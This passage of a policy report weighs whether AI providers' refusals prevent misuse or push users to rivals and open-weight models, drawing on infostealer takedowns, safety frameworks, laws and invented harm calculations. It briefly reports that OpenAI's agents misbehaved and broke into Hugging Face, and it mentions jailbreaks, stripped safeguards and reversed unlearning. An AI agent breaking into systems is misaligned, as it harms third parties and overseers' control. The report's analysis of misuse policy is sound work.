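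Many attackers switched to a rival service after police closed the one they used. After police closed the infostealer RedLine in October 2024, infections with a rival, LummaC2, surged. Police then acted against LummaC2 in 2025, and Red Canary saw attackers turn to Rhadamanthys. Sergey Shykevich of the security company Check Point told The Hacker News (2025) that the two closures had helped make Rhadamanthys one of the most widely used infostealers.

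In November 2025 police also closed Rhadamanthys as part of Operation Endgame, an international campaign against this kind of malware. Eurojust, the EU's agency for judicial cooperation, reports that the action took down 1,025 servers across Rhadamanthys and two other malware networks. SpyCloud's *Analyzing the Impact of the Operation Endgame Takedown on Rhadamanthys* found that new Rhadamanthys infections had dropped to almost nothing a month later. Most customers seemed to be leaving for competitors, especially an infostealer called Vidar. But Vidar had been growing since mid-September, so the closure can't explain all of its rise.

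The developer tried to return after about three weeks, but customers had reason to distrust him. They had lost their data, and police alleged that he had been secretly keeping the most valuable stolen information for himself. Nobody could be sure that the police weren't running the revived site. Customers who left also had to rebuild their attacks around different malware.

SpyCloud also reports that the operation reduced the total number of infostealer infections, though LummaC2's decline contributed to the drop. If so, displacement was incomplete even among professional thieves. SpyCloud and Proofpoint both sell security services and helped with the operation, so they have an interest in its success. In Proofpoint's data, malware targeted by Operation Endgame fell from 17% of email malware campaigns in March 2023 to 1% in September 2025. This suggests that attackers mostly stopped using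 the targeted malware, but they may not have sent less malware overall.

Other infostealers have proved harder to remove. *Operation Endgame Takes Down StealC and Amadey Infostealers* (Poireault, 2026) reports that police seized nearly 200 servers in June 2026. That action had evidently not eliminated StealC, which was a target again by November, according to *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* (Otto, 2026). *Operation Endgame malware takedown turns up over 6 million stolen logins* (Zorz, 2026) puts the November seizures at 235 servers across three malware networks.

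### What predicts displacement

Motivation seems to matter most. People who depend on a tool for their income will spend time and money replacing it, while someone acting on impulse may not look for another.

The closure of the HackForums section suggests that the difficulty of finding a substitute also matters. Rival chatbots advertise openly, so a refused AI user can probably find a substitute more easily than a booter's customer, who has to look for an illegal service that may have changed its address.

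However, an AI provider's refusals might reduce harm more than closing a booter does, because AI models differ more in quality than booters do. A booter customer who switches can do nearly as much harm as before, while a refused AI user may have to settle for a worse model.

The need for trust slowed the return of Rhadamanthys, but it would hardly slow someone moving from one well-known chatbot to another. Trust matters more for underground AI services, whose sellers may be lying about the product, as the makers of Xanthorox did.

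Repeated closures have mixed effects. Vu and colleagues saw more fear of arrest on HackForums than researchers had found five years earlier, and some operators left the market. But the operators who stayed got better at returning after a closure. Repeated bans probably affect AI users similarly. An amateur may tire of opening new accounts, but bans have little effect on a criminal group with software that opens them automatically.

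| AI misuse | Closest case | Likely displacement after one provider refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Undressing a stranger's photograph on impulse | Domestic gas, because convenience affects whether the act happens | Low |
| Hacking by novices | Customers of booters | Partial, and higher once they know other models |
| Organised fraud and data theft | Customers of Rhadamanthys | High, with some delay and expense |
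| State hacking and propaganda | None; a state can use its own staff and computers | Very high for routine work, lower if only the best closed model will do |

These are judgements from analogy, and the first row is the least certain because it groups a suicidal crisis with a cruel joke, which have little else in common. Biological weapons don't fit any of the cases. Someone who wants to build one may be as determined as any professional criminal but may also need much more help from the model, so the outcome could depend on how good the substitute model is.

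### Copied weights cannot be taken down

The booter figures can't be used to forecast the effect of an AI provider's refusals. A police seizure removes a supplier for everyone, at least briefly, while a refusal leaves every rival provider available. But an AI provider can keep refusing indefinitely, and a booter's closure lasts only until the site returns.

The most important difference from open-weight models is that police can close a booter or an infostealer service again after it returns. A booter needs a web address, servers and a way to take payments. Customers of the infostealer Rhadamanthys relied on its developer's control panel, and one believed police had broken into it and used it to reach customers' servers. Someone with a working copy of an open-weight model doesn't have to look for a new supplier, pay one or worry that the police are running the service.

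Displacement to open-weight models can build up over time. Booter customers may have to find another supplier after every police operation, and some give up each time. A person who has switched to a downloaded model doesn't have to look for another supplier unless they want a better model. Users of a hosted copy are more like booter customers, because the hosting company can cut them off.

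## Whether only sector-wide obligations prevent displacement

The argument for a sector-wide obligation is that refused users move to the least strict provider that can help them. A strict provider also loses honest customers who find its safeguards annoying or expensive, so it relaxes its rules to win them back. If this is right, voluntary restraint can't last, and providers will stay strict only if a duty binds them all.

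AI companies make this argument themselves. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, describes a collective action problem. If one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears has not yet arisen, but it would like outside bodies to oversee all relevant developers of the most advanced models and judge whether their arguments for safety are good enough.

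One objection is that common rules entrench large companies, which can spread the cost of testing and lawyers over more customers. A $10 million compliance bill is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but 20% for one that earns $50 million. Tse and colleagues count competition among the benefits of open-weight models, because the models make it easier to enter a market that a few well-funded firms dominate. Anthropic partly accepts the objection and wants regulators to spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens. But a user refused by a regulated company can turn to an exempt one.

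Critics also object that sector-wide obligations don't reach foreign suppliers or model weights that people have already downloaded. If so, these obligations would be another partial safeguard, and supporters would have to show that they prevent enough extra harm to justify their costs.

### How much a common duty could add

In the invented example used earlier to explain the displacement formula, one provider's refusals prevented 52% of the harm that refused users would have done. A fifth of those users went to another closed provider. Suppose a sector-wide duty to refuse stops all of that fifth from using another closed provider, and half of them give up while the other half switch to an open-weight model. The share of harm prevented then rises from 52% to 64%. If open-weight models are nearly as good as the refused one, with a relative harm of 0.9 instead of 0.6, the duty raises the share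 from 43% to 52%.

The sector-wide duty reduces harm in both cases, but the single provider's refusals account for most of the reduction, and users of open-weight models cause most of the harm that remains. The duty would matter more for people who rely on closed models, as most of the hackers in Cisco Talos' logs did, and less if the other companies' safeguards were easy to get past.

A sector-wide duty could also hinder honest researchers more than one company's refusal does. If the law made every provider refuse the same ambiguous requests, these researchers could turn only to open-weight models. The duty would do the least damage if it covered only plainly harmful requests, but most providers already refuse many of those.

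### Has competition weakened safeguards?

Safeguards can be expensive. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring, which samples every token and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, adds about 20% to the computing a model needs. OpenAI introduced it after its own agents misbehaved, so the figure doesn't directly measure the cost of catching criminal customers. But if computing made up half of a provider's costs, a similar safeguard would raise total costs by 10%, and a rival without it could charge less.

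Even so, the leading closed models' safeguards against hacking became stricter in 2026. GPT-6 Astra refused far more forbidden requests than GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic launched Fable 5 with classifiers that blocked many honest biologists. OpenAI also paused about two weeks of training and put its largest training run on hold. These companies were competing hard at the time, so competition evidently doesn't always weaken safeguards.

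The companies were not acting entirely freely, though. Anthropic, for example, added a classifier to Fable 5 after the US government restricted the model in June. Fear of new laws or lawsuits may have had a similar effect on other companies. What companies did in 2026 therefore doesn't show what they would do if governments left them alone.

The Pentagon dispute fits the argument better. Anthropic refused two uses, the Pentagon turned to Anthropic's rivals, and Google eventually accepted looser terms than OpenAI had. Competition is probably most damaging when a large, legitimate customer wants what a company refuses to provide. Safeguards against criminals weaken mainly if they drive away honest customers, so more accurate safeguards would reduce the competitive pressure without any new law.

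### Safety policies that depend on competitors

Companies plan for rivals being less careful. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the safeguards a model needs before release. It classes a capability as High if the capability significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it could open a completely new route. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires.

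OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, admit publicly that it is making the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI introduced it.

The condition about overall risk resembles the displacement formula. If a rival's model is just as good and serves everyone, relative harm is close to one and OpenAI's refusals prevent little. But OpenAI would be judging its own compliance, and it is easy to be stricter than a very lax rival. If OpenAI blocked 95% of dangerous requests and the rival blocked 30%, OpenAI could drop to 40% and still be stricter. Another company with a similar clause could then cite two lax competitors instead of one. Each change might add little risk, as with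 a series of open-weight releases that each look safe compared with the previous one.

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, but it was still applying the existing version on 1 September, when it rated Astra as its first model with Critical cyber capability. That rating meant Astra needed stronger safeguards.

Anthropic's policy (version 3.4, July 2026) works differently. Anthropic used to promise to bring the risks from its own models down to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. Since February 2026 it has separated its own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that some of these recommendations used to be unilateral commitments. Anthropic has also added "competitor-contingent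 commitments", under which it aims to follow the recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

This is evidence that a company will withdraw a promise because of what others might do. It is weaker evidence about refusals, because Anthropic commits to maintaining its basic safeguards against biological and chemical weapons (classifiers, access controls and searches for jailbreaks) regardless of what its competitors do. Its recommendations for developers are stricter than this commitment. For example, if a model could help a well-funded team design a new weapon, Anthropic thinks its developer should be able to argue that even such a team could not reliably jailbreak the model or use stolen weights.

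OpenAI's clause allows it to weaken its safeguards if a rival is lax, while Anthropic's would hold it to a higher standard if rivals met that standard too. Google DeepMind took a position similar to Anthropic's in February 2025, warning that its adoption of the protections in its *Frontier Safety Framework* might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced a third version of the framework that September, and Google DeepMind updated the announcement in April 2026.

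### What the law requires

Companies would have less reason to watch each other if the law set a common standard. The European Union came closest to setting one in December 2026.

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A code of practice explains how to comply. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes the code as voluntary guidance, but the Act's duties are binding. The code focuses on weapons of mass destruction, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI, and does not require every chatbot to refuse to write a phishing email.

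California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) mostly requires disclosure. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. This makes their voluntary promises enforceable, but it does little to constrain a company that promises little. The law also requires developers to report serious safety incidents.

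New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill after agreeing on changes that brought it much closer to California's law. Large developers will have to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours.

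| Law | Does it require safeguards against misuse? | Whom it mainly covers | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, against systemic risks, though providers choose the methods | Providers of the most capable models on the EU market | Covered if they pose systemic risk |
| California's SB 53 | Only those the developer has promised in its framework | Large developers of frontier models | Covered, with no special exemption |
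| New York's RAISE Act | Mostly disclosure and incident reports | Large developers of frontier models | Covered, with no special exemption |

Congress has passed no equivalent. Transformer reported in December 2026 on three major federal proposals: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before a company released an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. The power to block a release matters most for open-weight models, because the government can't block a model once people have copies of its weights. But any of these bills would have difficulty stopping a developer in China from publishing weights.

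The laws already in force have probably not determined how often leading models refuse. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU code. The company says there that it will keep using its separate Preparedness Framework where its own practices go beyond legal requirements. A legal minimum below what the strictest companies already do can still help by raising standards at the other companies, where refused users go.

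However, thresholds based on computing power and revenue leave a large gap. SB 53 covers companies that train frontier models, not companies that only host models trained by others. A small company could rent out an open-weight model with its safeguards removed and fall outside the law's main duties. For someone without the hardware to run a large model, that company would be one of the most convenient substitutes for a provider that refuses.

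### Downloadable models and the dispute of July 2026

Governments could try to limit displacement to open-weight models by restricting those models. In July 2026, shortly after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, many American companies feared that their government was about to do this. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, cites a report that the Trump administration was considering a ban on leading Chinese models. On 24 July, Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and others published a letter urging the government not to ban open-weight models, which OpenAI and Google later signed. On 27 July, dozens of companies led by Nvidia formed an alliance to build open-source tools for cyber defence.

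Nvidia argued that defenders need models they can inspect, adapt and run on their own machines, and cited Hugging Face's experience with closed models that refused to help. Nvidia also sells the chips that run open-weight models, so it had a commercial reason to oppose a ban. It is harder to see a commercial reason for OpenAI and Google to sign, because their main products compete with open-weight models. Their signatures are some evidence that not all large closed providers want regulation to remove their open competitors.

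Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he had never advocated a ban and would not support one. He called instead for pre-release government testing of every model above a certain capability level, open or closed. Whether open models add risk, he wrote, "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance".

An American ban on Chinese models would mostly restrict people who obey it. It could stop American companies from hosting the models, which would inconvenience criminals who rely on cheap hosted copies. But anyone who had already downloaded the models would still have them, so an attacker could keep using them while a defender in Hugging Face's position would lose a useful tool. A developer's own licence conditions also provide little control. In an example from Özcan and colleagues, Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but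 Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway.

Downloadable models also limit what criminal law can prevent. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Many countries prohibit such images, and mainstream providers refuse to make them. The prohibition may well deter many people, but others still use software that runs on their own computers.

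Testing before release is more promising because it happens before anyone has a copy of the model. But it needs every country with a capable developer to cooperate. Özcan and colleagues warn that one company can freely publish the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to open. If the United States blocked a risky American release and a Chinese company published an equally capable model a month later, the test would have delayed public access to that capability by only a month.

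### Making the weights themselves safer

Developers could also make open-weight models less useful to criminals before publishing them. The most durable method so far is to filter hazardous material out of the training data. Casper and colleagues describe a filter that took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, although it also removed many harmless documents.

Filtering training data seems to work best for whole fields of science, such as the parts of biology relevant to weapons. Even there, the results are mixed, since OpenAI found one version ineffective for gpt-oss. Filtering works less well for narrow topics and for general behaviour such as refusing harmful requests. Nobody yet knows how well it could work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Tse and colleagues add that a user can give a filtered model the missing information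 through a search tool, which would help someone who knows what to look for.

Other methods try to protect a model that has already learned something dangerous. Researchers have trained models to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge, but Tse and colleagues report that others defeated leading methods by training the models on as few as ten unrelated examples. Developers might confine dangerous capabilities to separate parts of a model and leave those parts out of the public release, but researchers have shown this only at small scale. Encryption could make a model run only with an authorised key, though nobody has demonstrated this on a frontier model. A model that runs only with its developer's permission would also no longer be open in the usual sense.

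Because none of these methods is reliable, Tse and colleagues want developers to treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one. They sort releases into three zones. A developer can publish the weights if the risk would stay acceptable even after someone stripped the safeguards. If the risk is tolerable only with controls, the developer should restrict access or release the model in stages. If the model crosses a red line, the developer should suspend the release.

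Z.AI helped write this framework, and its GLM models are among the best substitutes available to a hacker whom another provider has refused. The company still accepts that there can be reasons to withhold model weights, which is some evidence that standards can spread among providers without a law that binds them all. But Z.AI decides which zone its own models belong in, and it has an interest in publishing them.

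### Steps short of a common law

Providers can already cooperate to reduce displacement, most simply by sharing information about misuse, as OpenAI did when its tip led Anthropic to the Kenyan operator. Suppose a criminal uses four providers, and each has an independent 30% chance of detecting the misuse. If each provider bans the criminal only when it detects the misuse itself, the chance that all four do so is less than 1%. If they share what they find and all ban the criminal when any one of them detects the misuse, that chance rises to 76%.

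Sharing bans also multiplies mistakes. If each of four providers wrongly flags 1% of honest users, sharing bans would lock nearly 4% of them out of all four services. The providers' errors probably overlap, which would reduce both effects, but a shared ban still needs a good appeals process. Providers can avoid much of this problem by sharing jailbreaks instead of names. Anthropic (2026) describes plans from October 2024 for a process to share threat intelligence with partners as part of a rapid response to new jailbreaks. One company's discovery could then help the others fix the same weakness.

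Sector-wide customer checks would make it harder for a banned user to open an account elsewhere. They could also reach some users of open-weight models. Tse and colleagues argue that once a developer publishes weights, identity checks and monitoring have to move to hosting and distribution platforms. The largest models need hardware that few people own, so checks at hosting companies could cover many of their users. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to require developers, companies that host and run models, and others to secure their systems. A duty to check customers could apply to the same hosting companies.

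These checks would not stop a criminal who uses a stolen account, a foreign host or a smaller model at home. Platforms also lose track of restrictions. Tse and colleagues note that an original model's conditions often disappear when someone uploads a modified version.

An agreement among a few frontier developers would cover the capabilities that open-weight models don't yet have. When two or three companies' models are six months ahead of all others at hacking, those companies' refusals are enough to keep the newest abilities from most attackers for those six months. Anthropic's commitments that depend on what competitors do already allow for such an agreement, and OpenAI supports "collective action among frontier labs" alongside government intervention to control the pace of AI development.

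Under a voluntary agreement, each company would need to know that the others were complying. Özcan and colleagues complained in 2025 that nobody could verify whether developers followed their safety frameworks. Anthropic suggests that standards bodies and auditors could check companies' safety arguments until governments do. Competition law may also limit what rivals can agree about whom they serve. And a voluntary agreement binds only its members, so a newcomer with an equally strong model could ignore it. A law would be more durable, at least against newcomers within its jurisdiction.

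### Which kinds of misuse need a common duty

When misuse is impulsive, one company's refusals can prevent harm even without sector-wide obligations. The surge of sexualised images made with Grok suggests that one popular service can create much of the demand it serves, so that service can prevent a large share of the harm by refusing. Sector-wide obligations would still help with careless companies that won't refuse on their own.

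A sector-wide obligation would not be enough to prevent displacement in phishing, routine hacking and propaganda. Open-weight models are already good enough for much of this work, and a determined group can do some of it without AI. Rules for closed providers would still inconvenience novices and people who depend on hosted models, but they would hardly affect a professional with a downloaded model. The victim's defences are more likely to stop that attacker.

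The newest hacking abilities are different because very few companies have them. One company's refusal does little to prevent misuse if an equally capable rival will serve the same attacker, so the leading companies need to act together. They could agree to do this, with outside auditors, for the months before open-weight models catch up. Legislation becomes more necessary if one of them refuses to join or if commercial pressure starts to weaken the safeguards, which hadn't clearly happened by December 2026.

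Biological weapons provide the best argument for a binding duty. If the weights of a single capable model trained on unfiltered data were published, everyone could permanently have a substitute for models that refuse, and even a rare successful attack could kill a great many people. Voluntary standards are a poor defence when one developer's mistake is enough to make such a model available. But a duty that covered only companies running chatbots would miss the main danger. An effective duty would have to require testing, and perhaps data filtering, before anyone publishes the weights of a highly capable model, and it would have to bind developers in China as well as in the United States and Europe.

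## Whether a duty to serve would spread hazardous capabilities

A duty to serve would stop companies from making some refusals they consider necessary, unlike a sector-wide obligation, which would make reluctant companies refuse more. The danger would depend largely on how the duty was worded. People who call for "open access" to AI models mean several different rules, and most of the rules they have proposed for public access would leave safety refusals largely intact.

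### What "open access" can mean

The fullest proposal for a duty to serve, Ramzanali and Rajan's *AI Neutrality* (2026), would bar model providers from unreasonable discrimination between similar customers in price, speed, access or quality. Its sample statute is based on the part of the US Communications Act of 1934 that bars such discrimination by telephone companies. Its main example is Windsurf, a start-up whose coding tool relied on Claude and competed with Anthropic's own tool, Claude Code. In 2025, after reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf, Anthropic gave the start-up less than a week's notice that it would lose direct access to some Claude models.

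Anthropic cut off Windsurf for commercial reasons. Ramzanali and Rajan accept that providers may refuse terrorists and criminal groups, and their draft wouldn't require anyone to serve customers who are controlled by a foreign adversary or on a sanctions list. It would only require providers to treat similar customers alike, so a provider could still refuse to help any customer make a virus more transmissible, as long as it refused them all.

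The draft's exception for misuse is badly worded. It is one item in a list of things the law does not require a provider to do: "protect against malicious, deceptive, fraudulent, or illegal activity". Read literally, this frees providers from a duty to fight fraud but doesn't give them a right to refuse fraudsters. The rest of the paper makes clear that the exception is meant to give them that right, and a court would probably find it reasonable to ban a proven fraudster anyway. It is less clear whether a provider could ban someone on suspicion or reserve a model for vetted customers.

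Ramzanali and Rajan list other scholars who have discussed or called for neutrality or related rules, including Tejas Narechania, Ganesh Sitaraman and Fei-Fei Li. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) compares AI models to railways and the telegraph, which had to offer access without discrimination. Matt Huber and Holly Buck would go further and regulate large AI systems as public utilities. If utility regulation required providers to accept every lawful customer, it would threaten more safety refusals than a neutrality rule would.

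Reid (2024), in *Uncommon Carriage*, questions whether common carriage law is coherent enough to help judge internet regulation. The analogy to telephone companies is especially weak for AI, because a telephone company carries its customers' words while a model writes its own answers. A duty to accept a customer therefore need not include a duty to answer every request. TechFreedom (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects AI*, warns that if US courts don't treat a model's output as protected speech, the government could dictate what models must say. That objection applies more to a duty to answer than to a rule about prices.

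Some lawmakers want to ban discrimination by political viewpoint. As introduced in 2025, the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* would have barred AI systems that intentionally discriminate against people solely because of their political beliefs. It made exceptions for illegal speech, credible threats, obscenity and unlawful deepfakes. A provider could still have refused to help with fraud, hacking or weapons, since those refusals don't depend on the user's politics. Covert propaganda is harder to classify, because an operator banned for running fake accounts could claim that the provider banned it for its political message.

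Scott Babwah Brennen of New York University said the US Supreme Court had more or less rejected the bill's content moderation provisions, Pluribus News reported. Texas passed a much narrower law that, according to K&L Gates' *Pared Back Version of the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025), dropped most of the original 2024 proposal's duties on private companies.

Government contracts could also require access. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for US federal agencies, proposed a clause requiring AI suppliers to grant the government an irrevocable licence for "any lawful" use (Gibson Dunn, *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use-Rights Requirements*, 2026). The clause would override the supplier's own terms of service, according to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026), and Baker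 Botts interprets it as forbidding suppliers to maintain safety restrictions (*GSA's New AI Clause*). The proposal followed the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over the same demand.

Such a clause would not help a fraudster, because it covers only government work. However, agencies might use a model in lawful but harmful ways, or a supplier might discover a serious flaw and be unable to withdraw permission to use the model. A company that objects could still decline to sell to the government, though this could be expensive.

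Finally, a law could compel access to models that companies withhold from the public. The nearest proposal is Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act, which King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* describes. It would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to frontier models, but would not open those models to anyone else.

| Rule | Safety refusals that would probably remain legal | Safety refusals at risk |
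|---|---|---|
| Neutrality between similar customers | Limits that apply to everyone, and bans for proven crime | Bans on suspicion and vetted tiers |
| Full utility duty | Refusals of unlawful use | Bans on suspicion, vetted tiers, voluntary regional blocks and refusals of lawful but dangerous requests |
| Ban on viewpoint discrimination | Refusals unrelated to politics | Some bans for covert propaganda |
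| "Any lawful use" in government contracts | Refusals of unlawful government use, and all refusals to other customers | Limits on lawful government use |
| Compulsory access for the NSA | All refusals to the public | Withholding a model from the NSA |

The US government has meanwhile been restricting public access. In June 2026 it blocked Anthropic's strongest models, and about two weeks later it let the company supply Mythos to some "trusted" American firms (South China Morning Post, *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks*, 2026). In July, Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. By October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) was describing the administration's unpublished framework as a de facto licensing system. A duty to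 serve would therefore need an exception for cases where the government orders a company to refuse, and Ramzanali and Rajan's draft includes one.

### How much harm a duty would restore

In the displacement formula, a duty to serve lowers d, the share of harmful use that a provider refuses. If d falls from d₁ to d₂ and nothing else changes, the harm that returns is:

(d₁ − d₂) × (1 − Σ sᵢrᵢ)

The standard of proof alone could lower d a lot. Suppose a provider has 625 malicious users, who would each do the same amount of harm, and bans 1,000 accounts on suspicion. It is 80% sure that each of 400 accounts is malicious and 30% sure about each of the other 600. If those estimates are accurate, it has banned 500 malicious users, or 80% of the total, along with 500 honest ones. A law that allowed bans only when misuse was more likely than not would restore the 600 accounts. The provider would then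 ban 320 malicious users and 80 honest ones, so d would fall from 0.8 to about 0.5.

In the report's invented example, refused users still did 48% of the harm they would have done with the first provider. Cutting d from 0.8 to 0.5 would therefore add back 0.3 × 0.52, or about 16%, of the harm expected if the provider served everyone. A neutrality rule that lowered d only to 0.78 would add back about 1%. People might disagree much less about duties to serve if they said which rule they meant.

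If open-weight models improve until their relative harm is 0.95 instead of 0.6, refused users do 58.5% of the original harm, and the same rule restores about 12 points. If the models' relative harm reached 1, the rule would still restore 12 points, to the nearest whole number.

The added harm stays that high because only 30% of refused users in the example switch to open-weight models. Another 20% give up, and 30% carry on without AI and do less harm. A duty to serve gives both of these groups the first provider's help again, so near-parity between open-weight models and the provider's own removes the added harm only for users who would have switched.

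Better open-weight models would probably also attract more users. If half of those who gave up or worked without AI switched to open-weight models with a relative harm of 0.95, the rule would restore only about seven points. The harm the rule would add therefore depends on both how capable open-weight models are and how easy they are to find and run.

The calculation also assumes that only one provider changes its behaviour, but a legal duty would normally bind them all. People the first provider still refused would then find it easier to get help from another. Suppose the share of refused users who go to another closed provider doubles from 20% to 40%, and that half of the additional users would otherwise have used open-weight models and half would have worked without AI. With open-weight models back at 0.6, the duty restores about 20 points instead of 16. A study of one company's refusals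 would miss this effect.

### Three classes of capability

Refusing to help professionals with phishing, routine hacking and much propaganda achieves little, because open-weight models already do these tasks nearly as well as closed ones. A duty to serve could still do real harm if it covered misuse that depends on convenience, such as using Grok to undress strangers in photographs, even though open-weight image generators can do the same.

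Open-weight models will probably match other capabilities within months, including newer hacking skills that closed models now offer the public with safeguards. Aspen Digital, a policy programme of the Aspen Institute, cites the security-testing company XBOW's view that GLM-5.2 would have been the next Mythos if it had come out six months earlier. A duty that took effect immediately would give attackers these skills while defenders were still preparing. Delaying the duty until open-weight models caught up would avoid that harm, though the duty would still have drawbacks afterwards.

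The most dangerous capabilities are in restricted tiers, such as Claude Mythos without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on Fable. Suppose the provider of such a tier refuses a share d = 0.98 of harmful use. Of the people refused, 20% give up, 30% work without AI and do 5% of the harm they would have done with the restricted model, 45% use open-weight models and do 10%, and 5% find an equally restricted rival and do 90%. Together, the refused users do 10.5% of the harm they would otherwise have done. A duty to serve that lowered d to 0.5 would restore about 43 percentage points of the original harm, and each point might represent far more damage than in phishing.

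| Capability | Points of harm the duty restores (invented numbers) | What this means for a duty to serve |
|---|---|---|
| Already matched by open-weight models | About 12, or 7 if more people switch to them | Could be acceptable, except for impulsive misuse |
| Likely to be matched within months | About 16 at first, then about 12 | Wait until open-weight models catch up |
| Held in restricted tiers | About 43 | Exempt from the duty |

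Capabilities can move between these classes quickly. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and by October the open-weight GLM-5.3 was only slightly behind it on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. An exemption for restricted tiers should therefore be reviewed every few months. Dangerous biological capabilities may stay in the restricted class longer if developers keep filtering the relevant material out of open-weight models' training data.

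Restricted tiers also leak. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* reports that a small group of unauthorised users gained access to Mythos on launch day. Stanislav Fort, the founder of the security company AISLE, showed that eight much smaller models could detect a software flaw that Anthropic had presented as a frontier discovery. His result makes restricting Mythos look less valuable, although recognising a known flaw is easier than finding a new one. Aspen Digital reports that Niels Provos, a security researcher, reproduced some of Mythos' findings by giving older Claude models better supporting software. A regulator that tested models without such software could misclassify a capability.

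Restricting access to a model harms defenders. Bloomberg Government's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026) describes payment companies that wanted to use the model to search their own systems for flaws. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reports that technology leaders complained in a letter that the US government's action in June had "taken the best models away from defenders". Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations earlier that month, but most of those that might need it still had no access.

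A narrower duty could help these defenders by requiring a provider to publish its criteria for a restricted tier and apply them equally. An Indian payments company that met the criteria would then get the same access as an American bank, but a fraudster would still have to pass the vetting. Ramzanali and Rajan's ban on discriminating between similar customers could work this way.

Access alone may not make defenders much safer. Aspen Digital reports that by 22 May, Mythos Preview had found 1,587 confirmed flaws of high or critical severity in open-source software. Anthropic had told the software's maintainers about an estimated 530 of them, and the maintainers had fixed only 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. An attacker needs only one flaw that works, and a duty to serve would give defenders more flaws to fix without adding people to do the work.

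### The boiling frog

The claim that a duty to serve would add little danger rests on an argument about marginal risk. Bengio and colleagues describe the main objection to such arguments as the "boiling frog" problem, in which small increases in risk, each acceptable compared with the previous level, can add up to a danger nobody would have accepted at the start. If a regulator allowed every step that raised risk by no more than 5%, twenty steps could multiply the risk by up to about 2.7.

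A duty to serve could spread hazardous capabilities further, because open and closed models would each be used to justify the other. OpenAI already used a closed model as one of its comparisons for gpt-oss. If the law made closed providers serve freely because open-weight models were available, the next open-weight developer could compare its model with closed models that refuse less.

One reply is that using marginal risk keeps restrictions in proportion to the danger, which Bengio and colleagues accept as a reason to use it. If a provider refuses to explain something people can read about in any library, it inconveniences honest people without protecting anyone, however high the total risk is. A limit on total risk isn't enough to determine whether a particular refusal would do any good.

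Another reply is that society can adapt. Bengio and colleagues note that better defences could keep marginal risk low even as models improve. Figures on hacking from mid-2026 are discouraging. Aspen Digital cites data showing that attackers exploited flaws less than a day after disclosure on average, while the median time to fix flaws that the US government lists as known to be under attack had risen from 32 to 43 days. Lawmakers shouldn't assume that defenders have already caught up, though they may in time.

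Bengio and colleagues want companies or regulators to set a stable limit on tolerable risk before measuring marginal risk. That seems right for publishing weights, since nobody can recall them. The case is weaker for access to a closed model, which a provider can withdraw if it proves more dangerous than expected. But a duty to serve could take away that freedom, and it would then need to include a way to suspend access quickly, without waiting for new legislation.

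### Watching users instead of refusing them

A provider can monitor the people it serves, but someone who downloads a model can use it unobserved. Casper and colleagues note that researchers have difficulty tracing how open-weight models spread and what people do with them, which also makes it hard to know where to intervene. Serving a suspicious user might therefore be safer than driving them to an open-weight model.

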